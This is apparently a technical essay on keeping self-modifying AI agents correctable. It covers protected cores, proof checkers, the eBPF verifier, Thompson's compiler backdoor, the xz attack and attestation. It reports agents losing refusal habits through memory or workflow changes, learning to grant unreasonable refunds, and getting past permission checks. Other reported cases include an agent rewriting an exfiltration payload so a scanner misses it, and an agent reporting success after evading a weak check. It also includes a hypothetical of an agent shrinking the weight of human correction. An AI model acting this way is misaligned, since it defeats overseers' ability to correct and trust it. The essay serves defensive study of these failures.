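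Of 1,000 attempted self-modifications, the kernel blocked all 704 that targeted the core and allowed the other 296. The permitted level of autonomy was then set to zero, which acts as a kill switch, and the kernel blocked all of the next 300 attempts, including 91 harmless ones.

The same company built the kernel, the governed system and the adversary, and no outside team has yet attacked a live installation. The attacks came from a fixed taxonomy, so the 704 refusals are weaker evidence than refusals of 704 independent attacks would be. The researchers assumed that the adversary couldn't read the operator's signing key or alter the settings of the program that stores the policy. They tested only the authorisation decision and didn't confirm whether the changes the kernel allowed took effect and lasted.

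The 296 allowed changes counted as benign because they affected parts outside the core. Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge that the kernel has no formal policy on which self-modifications to permit. At the web shop, such a kernel would block the agent from rewriting the three rules. But it would allow new plug-ins for the test runner unless somebody had listed the test runner as part of the core, even though those plug-ins change what the approval rule achieves.

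### A fixed core doesn't keep behaviour fixed

Both designs limit what an agent may do, but not what it chooses to do within those limits. An agent that starts out careful may become careless as it gets better at its work.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compares agents before and after they changed themselves. One of them, SEAgent, operates a computer and trains its model on tasks chosen from its recent failures. After this training, it was less safe in most risk categories of a safety benchmark for computer-use agents. It also lost earlier habits, such as refusing some harmful requests and avoiding phishing sites.

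Two coding agents changed without any retraining of their models, and both became much less likely to refuse harmful requests.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of a coding agent | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow of another coding agent | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |

The agent whose memory changed had only summarised strategies from its ordinary programming work and read the summaries before new tasks. The other agent's workflow came from an automatic search for the one that solved the most coding problems. This seemingly harmless workflow made three attempts and combined them, but it tended to select the most detailed answer, which was often the most dangerous one when the request was harmful.

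The change can also be sudden. In a simulated customer service job, an agent behaved safely for more than 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety had fallen sharply.

Simple remedies helped only partly. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, it refused 66.9% of harmful requests, up from 54.4% but far below the original 99.4%.

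These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, several of them small, so the size of the decline may differ in current models. Gong and colleagues also caution that isolated failures don't prove that harm accumulates, and that researchers need to examine the intermediate versions. Shao and colleagues did this for two small models trained on tasks the models had generated, and found a gradual decline over 200 steps. However, the Darwin Gödel Machine's developers monitored its agents' performance and code changes and found no evidence of harmful behaviour. Together, these results suggest that decline is common enough to plan for but not inevitable.

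#### How useful shortcuts become habits

Chen and colleagues explain the decline this way: an agent keeps methods that worked and later uses them in situations where the conditions that made them safe no longer hold. This explanation doesn't assume that anything harmful entered the system. A method's success is evidence that it is useful, but doesn't give the agent permission to apply it more widely.

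Gong and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that gets past a permission check, earns a high score for finishing the task, and saves the trick as a reusable skill. A core should interrupt this sequence, because if it refuses the action, the trick fails and the agent has no success to learn from. The refund habit is different because the agent had permission to give refunds, so a core that checks only this permission would allow every one of them.

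#### Self-edits that weaken later correction

In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) object that people usually test what a system does now, but a system that edits itself may also change how it learns. They call a system teachable if human corrections can still produce general changes in its behaviour after any permitted series of self-edits.

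A simplified version of their example shows how a system could stop being teachable. Suppose each update to an agent is

update = a × (signal from task rewards) + b × (signal from human correction)

and the agent can edit a and b. If human corrections tend to lower its rewards, then making b smaller looks like an improvement. The agent may continue to pass every current test while b approaches zero. Its developers can still send corrections and the update procedure still runs, but the corrections have hardly any effect. No hostile intention is necessary.

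The experiment by Wang and colleagues, which they describe as a toy illustration, gives this argument little support. They trained a small classifier for a limited time and another for longer, then applied the same correction to both. Accuracy before the correction was almost identical, at 91.7% and 91.5%. The correction improved accuracy on a separate set of examples by 0.50 percentage points for the first classifier and 0.44 for the second. The reported spreads were 0.39 and 0.33, much larger than the 0.06-point difference between the two improvements. The experiment also didn't involve a classifier editing itself.

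The argument doesn't depend on this experiment. Wang and colleagues accept that hard limits on action are necessary, and often the best immediate defence, but object that they can block a harmful action without ensuring that the agent can learn from the refusal. They also conclude that any gate for approving self-edits must be out of the agent's reach, because otherwise the agent can optimise the gate as well. So their proposal also needs a protected core, which must additionally check that each edit leaves the agent correctable.

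### What bounded authority still secures

Let B(v) be the set of actions that version v of the agent attempts. As long as the core is correct and sees every consequential action, the actions that take effect are

B(v) ∩ P

where P is the set the rules permit. Whatever v is, this set never extends beyond P. If an agent's unsafe behaviour becomes more frequent, it will do more harm inside P, but the worst it can do there stays the same as long as the permitted actions keep their effects. The company should therefore choose P as if the agent were already under an attacker's control, which is also David C's advice about prompt injection.

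For the refund habit, this means the core limits how much the agent can refund as well as which types of action it can take. If the limit is £200 a day, an agent that has learned to refund everyone costs the shop at most £200 a day until somebody notices. The limit works even if the core can't detect that the agent's judgement has declined.

Bounded authority also lets the company correct the system without the agent's cooperation. If the agent no longer learns from correction, the company can still stop it and replace it with an earlier version. To do this, the company has to keep saved versions where the agent can't write, and it has to know which of them was still good. It loses the improvements made since that version.

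Replacement also has limits. Restoring a saved state in Agent libOS doesn't undo effects outside the system, such as a payment or a message. Bad lessons may also survive in skills, notes or other agents that learned from the discarded version. Chen and colleagues found little evidence that current methods can remove an influence from everything derived from it. A repair has to cover every place where the influence could return, because one working path is enough for an attacker.

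A more serious weakness is that the bound on harm holds only while the permitted actions keep the same effects. If the agent can rewrite the deploy service, permission to "deploy an approved build" becomes permission to do whatever the new service does.

The company can reduce this risk by listing the components that determine what each permission actually does, and treating a change to any of them as a consequential action. At the web shop, the list would include the deploy service and the test runner whose results the human approver reads. The helper tool can stay off the list as long as it has only the agent's own rights and nobody else relies on its output. Agent libOS could enforce the list by withholding write access to those components, and the Unfireable Safety Kernel could enforce it by including them in its protected core. The agent could still propose a new version of the deploy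 service but would need someone else's approval to install it.

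## Checking new components before they are admitted

The web shop's agent may propose a new version of the deploy service, but someone else has to approve it. If the agent proposes changes every day, people won't read them all carefully. A fixed program could do part of the review by examining each new component once, before it first runs, and installing only those that pass. The core then has fewer actions to check, and the same program can check components that nobody has thought of yet.

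### Code that comes with a proof

Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describes how to run a program safely without trusting whoever wrote it. The consumer, who will run the program, publishes a safety policy that lists the operations a program may perform, the conditions for each, and what the program and its surroundings may assume about each other. The producer, who writes the program, must supply a proof that the program obeys the policy.

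The consumer's software computes a logical statement, called the verification condition, from the code. If this statement is true, the program obeys the policy. A small checker then confirms that every step of the producer's proof is valid and that the proof ends in this statement. The consumer relies on the policy, the software that computes the condition and the checker, but not on the producer's honesty or skill. Checking a proof is mechanical even when finding one is very hard, and Necula estimated that a simple checker needs only a couple of pages of code.

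Suppose the agent writes a tool that clears part of a buffer, a reserved stretch of memory with 100 slots numbered 0 to 99. The core tells the tool how many slots to clear, n:

```
i = 0
while i < n:
    buffer[i] = 0
    i = i + 1
```

The policy allows writes only to slots 0 to 99, and promises the tool that n will be a whole number from 0 to 100. The agent adds a loop invariant, a statement that is true whenever the program reaches the loop's test. Here the invariant is i ≥ 0. The verification condition has three parts:

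1. The invariant is true at the start: 0 ≥ 0.
2. Every write is allowed: if i ≥ 0, i < n and n ≤ 100, then 0 ≤ i ≤ 99.
3. Each pass through the loop keeps the invariant true: if i ≥ 0, then i + 1 ≥ 0.

All three follow from simple arithmetic and hold for every permitted n. If the agent had written `i <= n`, the second part would be false when i and n are both 100, so no valid proof would exist and the core would reject the tool. If someone altered the tool to write 7 instead of 0, the old proof would still pass, and the tool would still obey the policy. Necula concludes that tampering with the code or the proof is either detectable or harmless.

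"Harmless" here means harmless under the policy. If the deploy service took its build number from this buffer, the proof wouldn't stop the tool from choosing the wrong build.

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, had already tried the method on packet filters, small programs that pick out the network messages an application wants. The operating system checked each filter's proof once, in 1 to 3 milliseconds, and then ran the filter inside its kernel without further checks. Producing the proofs was the main practical difficulty. Language models can now do some of that work, as they did for Tether.

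Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, tried to find out how small the trusted part could be. Their system checks that a program never executes an illegal instruction or uses memory outside a given range. Its trusted computing base has fewer than 2,700 lines, compared with 36,000 for an earlier proof-carrying system and 50,000 to 200,000 for ordinary Java virtual machines. But 1,865 of those lines define what "safe" means, mostly by describing what each processor instruction does. An error in that definition could make even an accurate checker accept a proof of the wrong theorem.

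### The eBPF verifier

Linux provides a long-running test of a checker that decides which code to admit. Its eBPF system lets people load small programs into the kernel, for example to filter network traffic. According to eBPF Docs' *Verifier*, Linux translates these programs into machine code and runs them in kernel mode, where a bad one could corrupt memory, leak secrets or crash the machine. The verifier therefore examines every program as it is loaded. According to *Keel* (2026), it checks that the program uses memory safely, has bounded control flow and finishes on every input.

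eBPF programmers usually supply no proof that their programs are safe, so the verifier has to establish this itself. To do so, it tracks the range of values each variable could have. Ranges are quick to compute but lose information. Suppose x is between 0 and 10 and y is 10 − x. Their sum is always 10, but a checker that keeps only a range for each variable calculates that the sum could be anything from 0 to 20. It would therefore reject a program that writes to slot x + y of an 11-slot buffer, although the write is safe.

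#### Pressure to grow

Rejections like this create work for programmers. Wu, Feng and colleagues report in *VEP* that people often have to rewrite a program repeatedly to get it past the verifier. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) found that the verifier's error message marks where checking stopped, which can be far from the real problem. Alden (2025) notes in *In search of a stable BPF verifier* that new kernels can also break eBPF programs that worked before.

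The verifier's developers have responded by adding code. *bpf verifier complexity* (pchaigno, 2019) charts the verifier's growth since Linux 3.18. It counts a second source file from version 5.5 onward, when the verifier began to check data types in programs that trace the kernel's activity. The file that declares the verifier's data structures has 1,090 lines, including comments, in Tangled's *Linux kernel mirror (for testing)*. In August 2026, according to the *History log of /linux/kernel/bpf/diagnostics.c*, the developers redesigned the verifier's error reports to show the events that led to each rejection.

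Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues spent four years using automatic tools to verify the part of the verifier that tracks values. They found that some of its operations were unsound in isolation, meaning that the computed range could leave out a value the program might produce. A later step shared by all the operations corrected these errors, so the verifier as a whole was right. But anyone who changed that step could have exposed the errors without touching the operations that contained them.

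#### Back to proofs

In November 2025, Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, proposed BCF, a partial return to Necula's design. When the verifier's ranges are too loose for it to accept a program, software outside the kernel does the difficult reasoning and sends back a proof, which the kernel only has to check. BCF still adds code to the kernel, with 2,143 new lines in the first of its four sets of changes.

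Keel's developers found 13 previously unknown bugs in the new proof checker, some of which could have let unsafe programs into the kernel. They wrote a replacement in Lean and proved it correct. Its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the proof, so nobody can stall the kernel by submitting a proof that takes very long to check. But BCF still uses the old verifier for most of the analysis, according to an abstract for the Linux Plumbers Conference (2026), so proving the proof checker correct doesn't prove the whole admission check correct.

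Any checker that people rely on is likely to face the same pressure. No algorithm can accept every safe program and reject every unsafe one, so a checker that never admits an unsafe program has to reject some safe ones, and their owners will ask for exceptions or cleverer analysis. Proof-carrying code moves that analysis to the producer's side, where mistakes are harmless, but it can't stop the policy from growing. If the web shop's tools may only fill buffers, one rule is enough, but tools that open files, send email and issue refunds need a rule for each operation.

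### Checking an agent's new skills

A proof about a program depends on an exact description of what each instruction does. Appel and colleagues could write such a description for a processor, but nobody can write one for a skill whose instructions are in English, because the effect of those instructions depends on how a model interprets them.

Christodorescu and colleagues compare skills and tool descriptions to the scripts that a web page loads from elsewhere. A browser can confirm where a script came from and that it hasn't changed since the site's developer approved it. But agents usually have no reliable record of where an instruction came from, so companies often rely on scanners that search new skills for signs of an attack.

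In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested such checks in two open-source agent systems, Hermes and OpenClaw. They tried to get 40 harmful payloads saved as lasting changes to the agent.

| How the new skill enters | Payloads stopped |
|---|---|
| Hermes, from its own review of past work, with no scan | 0 of 40 |
| Hermes, through normal installation, with a scan by a language model | 1 of 40 |
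| OpenClaw, after a wait for the user's approval | 40 of 40 |

One payload openly asked the agent to send a credential to an outside address. Hermes rewrote it as a function that appeared to validate login tokens by sending each one to that address, and the scanner missed this version. OpenClaw's perfect score should be read cautiously because it counts every payload that reached the queue as stopped, and the test didn't measure how many of them a busy user would have approved.

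### Two harmless tools

Even a perfect check of each component would miss dangers that arise only when components are combined. Suppose the agent adds a tool that reads order files and another that emails text to any address. Each might pass a strict review because neither can both open files and send their contents. But an agent with both tools can email the customers' details to a stranger. Lin and colleagues use a similar pair of tools to argue that dangerous abilities can appear without anyone creating a dangerous tool.

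Testing every combination of tools soon becomes impossible, because the number of combinations roughly doubles with each new tool. Twenty tools form 190 pairs but 1,048,555 combinations of two or more, and the result can also depend on the order in which the agent uses the tools.

A library can also become less safe when the agent removes a tool. Lin and colleagues argue that if an agent keeps the tools that finish tasks fastest, it will tend to drop those that validate inputs or check permissions, since these take time and sometimes block a task. They reason from how selection works and don't measure the effect. An admission check would miss such a removal because it runs only when something is added. If the mailer was safe only because a wrapper checked each address, the company has to require approval to remove the wrapper, or put the address check in the core, where the agent can't drop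 it.

#### Testing the whole agent

A company could test each new version of the agent as a whole instead. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, give a statistical rule for this. Each round, the company compares up to K candidate versions with the current one on m fresh tasks, scoring failures from 0 to 1. It adopts a candidate only if the measured improvement is greater than

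√(2 ln(KT/δ) / m)

where T is the number of rounds and δ is the accepted chance that any of the comparisons misleads. With five candidates a round, 100 rounds and δ = 5%, the company needs 1,843 new tasks each round to confirm an improvement of just over 10 percentage points. For one point it needs more than 184,000. The tasks have to be fresh, because an agent that has already learned from a test can pass it without being better.

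The rule also concerns average performance on the kinds of task seen so far. A combination of components that leaks customer data once in 100,000 tasks would hardly change the average, so a version could pass because it is faster even though it is more dangerous. Wei and colleagues warn that a plug-in that works correctly by itself can change how other components behave, and that compatible interfaces don't make a combination safe. They list validating the behaviour of combined components as an open problem.

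### CONTINUITY

Some failures happen because information gets lost between components, and a contract can prevent those. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026), published in September by the company ZAST.AI, describes a policy gateway that approves a payment to "merchant 9". The next component, an adapter, has to replace that name with a bank account number, but it inserts an attacker's account and signs the result. The last component finds a valid signature and a permitted type of action, so it pays the attacker. The signature proves who made the change but not that the account belongs to merchant 9.

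In CONTINUITY, each component has a contract with four parts: what it assumes about its input, what it guarantees about its output, which fields it must not change, and which it may change and how. For example, the adapter may replace a merchant's name only if a trusted directory has signed a statement linking that name to that account. The request carries these records, so a verifier can check the whole chain before anything happens.

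Zheng and Yang prove that every protected effect has a valid chain of records behind it, even if an attacker controls the model, provided that seven conditions hold:

1. The request starts from a trusted source, with a signed grant of authority.
2. Each component's assumptions match what earlier components guarantee.
3. Security-related fields stay the same or change only in a verified way.
4. Nothing increases authority without a separate grant, and untrusted data stays marked as untrusted.
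5. The final permit names the exact action.
6. Immediately before acting, the last component confirms that the permit is current and unused.
7. No other path leads to the same effect.

The proof is by induction along the chain of records. The first record is genuine, and each permitted step preserves the properties that matter, so the last record is also sound. The permit links the effect to that last record.

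The tests compared this design with simpler ones, using 32 types of fault in four kinds of work.

| Controls in place | Attacks that caused a harmful effect |
|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | 100% |
| Policy check at the gateway | 96.9% |
| Permit for the exact final action | 81.3% |
| Policy check and exact permit together | 65.6% |
| CONTINUITY | 0 of 2,560 |

In the fourth row, both controls work, but nothing connects the action that the gateway approved with the action that the permit names. CONTINUITY also completed all 700 harmless tasks. However, the same people designed the faults and the defence, and no language model took part, so the zero shows only that the program enforces its own rules on these cases, not how often real attacks would succeed. The trusted code has 1,523 lines, and nobody has proved that it matches the theorem.

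At the web shop, such a chain could tie the human's approval to the exact build that goes live, which is the repair Hardy's principle suggested. The component that deploys the build would have to be out of the agent's reach.

#### What the contracts can't repair

If an attacker steals a key that may issue grants, the chain carries the attacker's authority. If the trusted directory lists the wrong account for merchant 9, every check passes and the money goes to the wrong place. An effect that bypasses the final component is not protected. Zheng and Yang also exclude secrets that leak through permitted text or timing, so an agent could still hide a customer's details in an ordinary reply.

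New tools also pose a problem, because the company fixes each component's position, key and contract in advance, and a tool the agent has just written has none of these. Someone has to write its contract, and Zheng and Yang say that changes to contracts need the same review as other security code. The prototype handles only one kind of permitted change, replacing a name with an address. CONTINUITY therefore makes it clearer what a reviewer has to approve, but it doesn't remove the need for review.

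### Which properties survive composition

A limit on single steps usually still holds when tools are combined. If every tool writes only to slots 0 to 99, then so does any combination of them, because each step comes from one of the tools. A rule about a sequence of steps may be broken even if each tool obeys it alone, because different tools can supply different parts of the sequence.

| True of each tool alone | Still true of the tools together? |
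|---|---|
| It writes only inside its own buffer | Yes, all writes stay inside those buffers |
| It has no rights beyond the agent's own, as in Agent libOS | Yes |
| It can't both read a secret and send a message | No, one tool can read and another send |
| It always finishes | No, two tools can keep starting each other |
| It improves the agent's test results | No, two improvements can interfere |

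The "yes" answers hold only while each tool's assumptions stay true. The proof about the buffer tool assumed that n is at most 100. If another tool later sends it an n of 500, the proof no longer applies, and the buffer tool writes far outside its buffer. The core can prevent this by checking n at every call, which takes very little computation.

For the properties that don't survive, the core has to monitor the agent while it runs. It can give all the tools one shared time limit. It can also apply Schneider's rule against sending after reading to all the tools together, though this will block some harmless messages. An admission check can reduce this monitoring but can't replace it.

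The company also has to repeat some checks on tools that haven't changed. The reader was harmless until the company added the mailer, so that addition is a reason to check the reader again. To know which old approvals a new component affects, the company needs a record of the assumptions behind each approval.

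## The core's own dependencies, updates and replacement

People's confidence in the core rests on assumptions about software outside it. A compiler turns its source code into a program, a boot loader starts that program, configuration files set its limits, and an update service replaces it. The second condition, that nothing outside the core can alter it or anything it depends on, is therefore hardest to meet here.

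Suppose the company compiles the core on the same server that builds its web shop, and the agent maintains that server. The agent can't edit the core's source code, but it can replace the compiler.

### Thompson's compiler

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained how a compiler can add hidden code to a program whose source is clean. Developers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, so each version compiles the next. An attacker can exploit this in three steps:

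1. Change the compiler's source so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program.
2. Add a second change, which inserts both changes whenever the compiler compiles itself.
3. Compile this version once, install it and restore the original source.

Anyone who then reads the source of the login program or the compiler will find nothing wrong. Recompiling doesn't help, because the installed compiler puts both changes back. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects against this attack, and that an attacker could do the same with an assembler, a loader or processor microcode.

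Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) reports that nobody ever detected it. But according to *Trusting Trust*, a set of notes on the lecture, someone noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. If so, a mistake in the attack exposed it, and reading the source would still not have revealed it.

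### Checking the compiler or its output

Wheeler's remedy, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler to check the first. Let c(s, X) be the program that compiler X produces from source code s. The company has a compiler A, its published source s, and an unrelated compiler T. It computes

B = c(s, T), then C = c(s, B)

and compares C with A, bit by bit. B usually has different instructions from A, because T translates programs in its own way. But if A is honest, A and B both behave as s specifies, so they produce identical output from the same source. A normally reproduces itself when it compiles s, so C should be identical to A. If A contains Thompson's hidden code and T doesn't insert it, B and C lack that code, and the comparison fails.

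T may be slow, or even contain hidden code, as long as this doesn't affect the result. In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2009) proved that the method works under stated assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one with a deliberate backdoor. A match confirms that the compiler corresponds to its source, but the test doesn't detect flaws in the source itself.

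seL4's translation validation checks the compiler's output instead, as described earlier. Sewell, Myreen and Klein, in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, convert the C code and the finished program into the same simple language and pair up their functions. For each pair, they ask an automatic solver to find an input that makes the two functions behave differently. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the functions match. This catches honest compiler bugs as well as Thompson's attack. It covered 9,500 lines of C and 11,736 machine instructions, but only at a lower level of compiler optimisation, which slowed system calls by 15% to 20%.

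A proof can also be about the compiled bytes instead of the source code. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) proves a theorem about the exact bytes of xv6, a small Unix-like operating system used in teaching. Because the theorem is about the build's output, nothing that happened during the build can invalidate it. The company would still have to make sure that the machine loads those bytes.

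### The xz backdoor

In 2024 an attack reached the OpenSSH server, which decides who may log in to a computer remotely, through liblzma, a data-compression library from the xz package. OpenSSH's own developers didn't use liblzma.

Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, traced how the OpenSSH login server came to load liblzma, a compression library it didn't need. Debian and several other Linux distributions had modified OpenSSH to notify systemd, the software that starts and manages services, when it was ready. The modification used a library called libsystemd, which depends on liblzma. Malicious code in liblzma could therefore interfere with logins without changing OpenSSH's source code.

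Freund noticed that logins were using a lot of processor time. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, and a tool that checks for memory errors also reported problems. Few distributions had adopted the affected versions of xz by then, and those that had were mostly using them in pre-release versions. But the discovery depended on a side effect that a more careful attacker might have avoided, and inspecting OpenSSH's own code would not have revealed the attack.

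The dependency was easy to remove, because telling systemd that a service is ready doesn't require a large library. In July 2024, OpenSSH (2024) added its own code to do this without libsystemd. Ubuntu also removed libsystemd from its login server, citing the backdoor as a reason to minimize dependencies.

An oversight kernel is exposed in the same way to every library that runs inside its program, including those that other libraries bring in. On seL4, a designer could put the compression code in a separate program with no right to access the core's memory. A flaw in that code could still corrupt the data the program returns, but it couldn't rewrite the core's decisions.

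### Patches, ports and their proofs

The same OpenSSH release fixed a critical flaw in OpenSSH's own code. The flaw had been present since version 8.5 and could let an attacker run programs with full control of the machine. So freezing a core forever would also preserve its mistakes. But every change to a verified core can invalidate its proof, and Tweag (2026), a software consultancy, counts proof maintenance among the biggest burdens of formal proof.

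In seL4, the effort needed to verify a change has depended more on how many parts of the proof it affects than on how much code it adds. Klein and colleagues report that one new system call, which combined several existing ones, took a day to design and write and less than a person-week to verify. Another change added single-use capabilities for sending replies. It affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify, because it broke assumptions that the proof relied on throughout the kernel. At the web shop, a fourth rule might take little work to verify if it stands alone, while a new definition of "approval" could affect the whole proof.

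Ports can take less work with experience. In the seL4 (2025) summit abstracts, Klein reports that the share of Arm platforms with a verified version rose from 13% to 90% in a year, and that one new port needed no work from proof engineers.

The verification tools need maintenance too. Spinale (2025) reported in *A Deep Dive into seL4's Binary Verification Story* that the translation validation tool needed work to catch up with changes in both seL4 and GCC. In a rewrite then under way, the part that checks a proposed argument was complete, but the part that searches for one was not. A team that upgrades its compiler can lose the assurance that the binary matches the source, even if the kernel's code hasn't changed.

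#### From Python to Rust

Many cores will have no complete proof, so their developers need another way to check a new version. Dobrin and Chmiel wrote the Unfireable Safety Kernel in Python and then rewrote it in Rust, partly because a running Python program can replace its own functions. They sent 1,000 generated requests to both versions, with the same signing key and a fixed clock. Apart from four fields they expected to differ, such as timestamps, all the responses matched byte for byte. Both versions also rejected the same 17 types of attack, with identical error messages.

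After deployment, Dobrin and Chmiel started a daily test of 570 cases against the live kernel and the separate Python program that holds part of its policy. The first run found nine differences that an earlier, sample-based check had missed. Some concerned error codes or badly formed requests, but others involved "decision drift" and changes in the order of checks. They sorted the nine into faults in the new code and outdated expectations in the tests but didn't give the number of each, so it isn't clear how many could have let a forbidden action through.

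The 1,000 matches were good evidence about the kinds of request in that test, but weaker evidence about the live system, where the kernel also depended on its settings and on another program. Keeping the old version available for comparison is an easy precaution, though comparing the two versions can't reveal a mistake they share.

### Signed releases, attestation and keys

The overseers also need to know that the version they approved is the one running. A developer can sign a release by computing its digest (a short code that changes if any byte of the file changes) and signing the digest with a private key. Attestation is a signed statement about which software a machine is running.

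Dobrin and Chmiel link several such records into a chain, from the source code to the kernel's individual decisions. A background program compares the digest of the running kernel with a list of releases signed by the operator and raises an alert if it finds no match.

| Record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed source code | Someone with the key approved this source | Whether the source is safe |
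| Signed build record | Which source and build process the builder reports | Whether the compiler added anything |
| Attestation of the running kernel | The approved program is running | Whether its settings are the approved ones |
| Signed log of decisions | What the kernel permitted | Harm done before anyone reads the log |

The gap in the third row matters for this kernel because part of its policy is a list of patterns that can change while the system runs, and an empty list means "allow everything". Emptying the list would not change the kernel's digest, so Dobrin and Chmiel treat that as a privileged operation. An attestation that also covered the settings would show the change, but people would still have to judge whether the new settings were right.

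Attestation also depends on whatever produces the statement. An attacker who controls the operating system that computes the digest can make it report the expected value. Some machines therefore use a separate chip to measure the software as it loads, so anyone relying on the attestation must trust the chip and its manufacturer instead.

A valid signature doesn't show whether the person who holds the key is malicious. In the discussion of the xz backdoor, Liguori (2024, *Re*) concluded that the attacker clearly had access to the key for signing releases. Part of the malicious code was in the release files but not in the project's public source. OpenSSH now stores its automatically generated files with the signed source, so that the source and the release should match exactly. This makes extra code in a release easier to find, but a malicious developer could still put the code in both places.

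The operator's separate key protects the Unfireable Safety Kernel's log from a compromised kernel. It doesn't stop the operator from signing a malicious policy, although outsiders may detect this later. Requiring several people to sign would reduce this risk, and Dobrin and Chmiel have a prototype of this. At the web shop, the agent mustn't hold the release key or control a service that signs whatever it receives. Such a service would be a confused deputy with power over the core.

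### Faster attacks and faster proofs

AI shortens the time a company has to repair a core. Alistair Woodman of the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation writes in the seL4 (2026) summit abstracts that AI code analysis went from "annoying AI-slop" in early 2025 to finding critical vulnerabilities in early 2026. Developers can use such analysis to find and fix flaws first, but attackers can use it too, so waiting months for a new proof before installing a patch has become more dangerous.

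AI also reduces the work of writing the proofs. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) describes a prover that proved 52% of 660 important seL4 theorems, up from 27% in earlier work. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes a system that combines a language model with conventional proof tools and proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in another seL4 test set. The sets differ, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Both tests used theorems that people had already stated and proved, so they didn't cover the harder task of deciding what to prove about a new system.

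Complete projects are better evidence of what AI can now do. Kaashoek and Zeldovich needed 102 days to build their method and verify xv6, with AI agents writing most of the detailed proofs. The researchers still designed the overall approach, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code and the proof has about 1.6 million, or about 240 lines of proof per line of code, compared with about 24 for seL4's first proof. Part of the difference is because the xv6 proof works at a lower level of detail and xv6 can run on several processor cores at once. The xv6 theorem doesn't cover leaks between programs or guarantee that the system keeps making progress.

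In *SafeJIT* (2026), AI agents guided by one researcher built a small just-in-time compiler, which produces machine code while a program runs, and verified it down to that machine code in four weeks. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) estimates that agents reduced the cost of verified security software by a factor of 20 to 40.

Agents can also take over much of the maintenance. Lean (2026), the project behind the Lean proof checker, describes a 39,000-line verification of part of a programming language. Claude repaired broken proofs and handled routine cases, but people still had to find new proof strategies. If this holds for oversight kernels, small patches will benefit most, while a redesign will still need experts.

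### When the overseen system writes the proof

The company might ask the web shop's agent to write a patch for the core and prove it correct. As with proof-carrying code, the company would rely on the proof checker rather than on whoever wrote the proof, which makes this less risky than it sounds. Bernstein (2026) observes that people with enough confidence in proof checkers already let language models write the proofs.

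An agent that produces millions of lines of proof might stumble on a flaw in the proof checker, or look for one. The seL4 Foundation notes that its prover, Isabelle/HOL, has only a small amount of code that people must trust, and that a separate small program can recheck the proofs. The company should run both on a machine that the agent can't change. It should also confirm that the proof adds no assumptions of its own, since a false assumption can make any theorem provable.

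Even a perfect checker confirms only that the proof establishes the stated theorem. Suppose the theorem is "the core permits a deployment only with a valid approval", and the agent also writes the definition of "valid". The definition might require a human's signature but not require the approval to name the build being deployed. The proof could then be flawless even though the core would let build 42 through with an approval for build 41.

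Agents have made this kind of mistake without any sign of hostile intent. *The Prover Is the Judge* reports an encoder that worked for only one set of parameters and a key calculation with its inputs in the wrong order. Both passed every check because the specifications didn't rule out the errors. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success. The model of the hardware can also be wrong. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official RISC-V model they used, as well as 11 bugs in xv6.

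People therefore have to read the theorem, the definitions it uses and the assumptions about hardware, even if nobody reads the proof. In *SafeJIT*, an agent wrote the specifications for a second type of processor and coordinated the proofs. For an oversight kernel, the company should keep the specification outside the agent's reach and require a person to approve every change. This is practical only while the specification stays short.

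### Choosing a successor

The company may eventually want to replace the core. It could let the old core install a new one automatically if the new one comes with a proof that it obeys the three rules. If the new core will choose its own successor in the same way, the company would also want a guarantee about every later version. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, limits what the first core can prove about those versions.

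Let T be the logical system in which the core checks proofs, strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and let □P mean "T proves P". It would be natural for T to include the principle □P → P, which means "if T proves P, then P is true". Löb's theorem is:

if T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

So T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only if it can already prove P. If T could prove this for every P, it could prove every statement, including false ones.

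The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □P → P but can't prove P. Then adding "P is false" to T gives a new consistent system, T*. Since T* proves both □P → P and that P is false, it proves that T doesn't prove P. But this is equivalent to T* being consistent, so T* would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's result rules out.

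*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applies Löb's theorem to an agent that acts only when it can prove, in a theory T, that the action serves its goal. The agent considers building a successor that uses the same test. It knows that the successor will take an action b only if T proves "b serves the goal". To approve the successor, it has to conclude from this that b does serve the goal, even for actions and proofs it hasn't seen. That requires □P → P (if T proves P, then P is true), which T can't prove in general.

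The first agent could use a stronger system that assumes T is sound. But the successor, which has only T, would then need a still weaker system for its own successor, so each generation would lose some reasoning power. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle but considered the underlying puzzles only partly solved.

The obstacle doesn't arise when the current core checks one fixed property of the next program. T can prove that a successor permits deployments only with a matching approval by working through the successor's code, much as the seL4 proof does. The proof doesn't have to assume that whatever the successor later proves is true.

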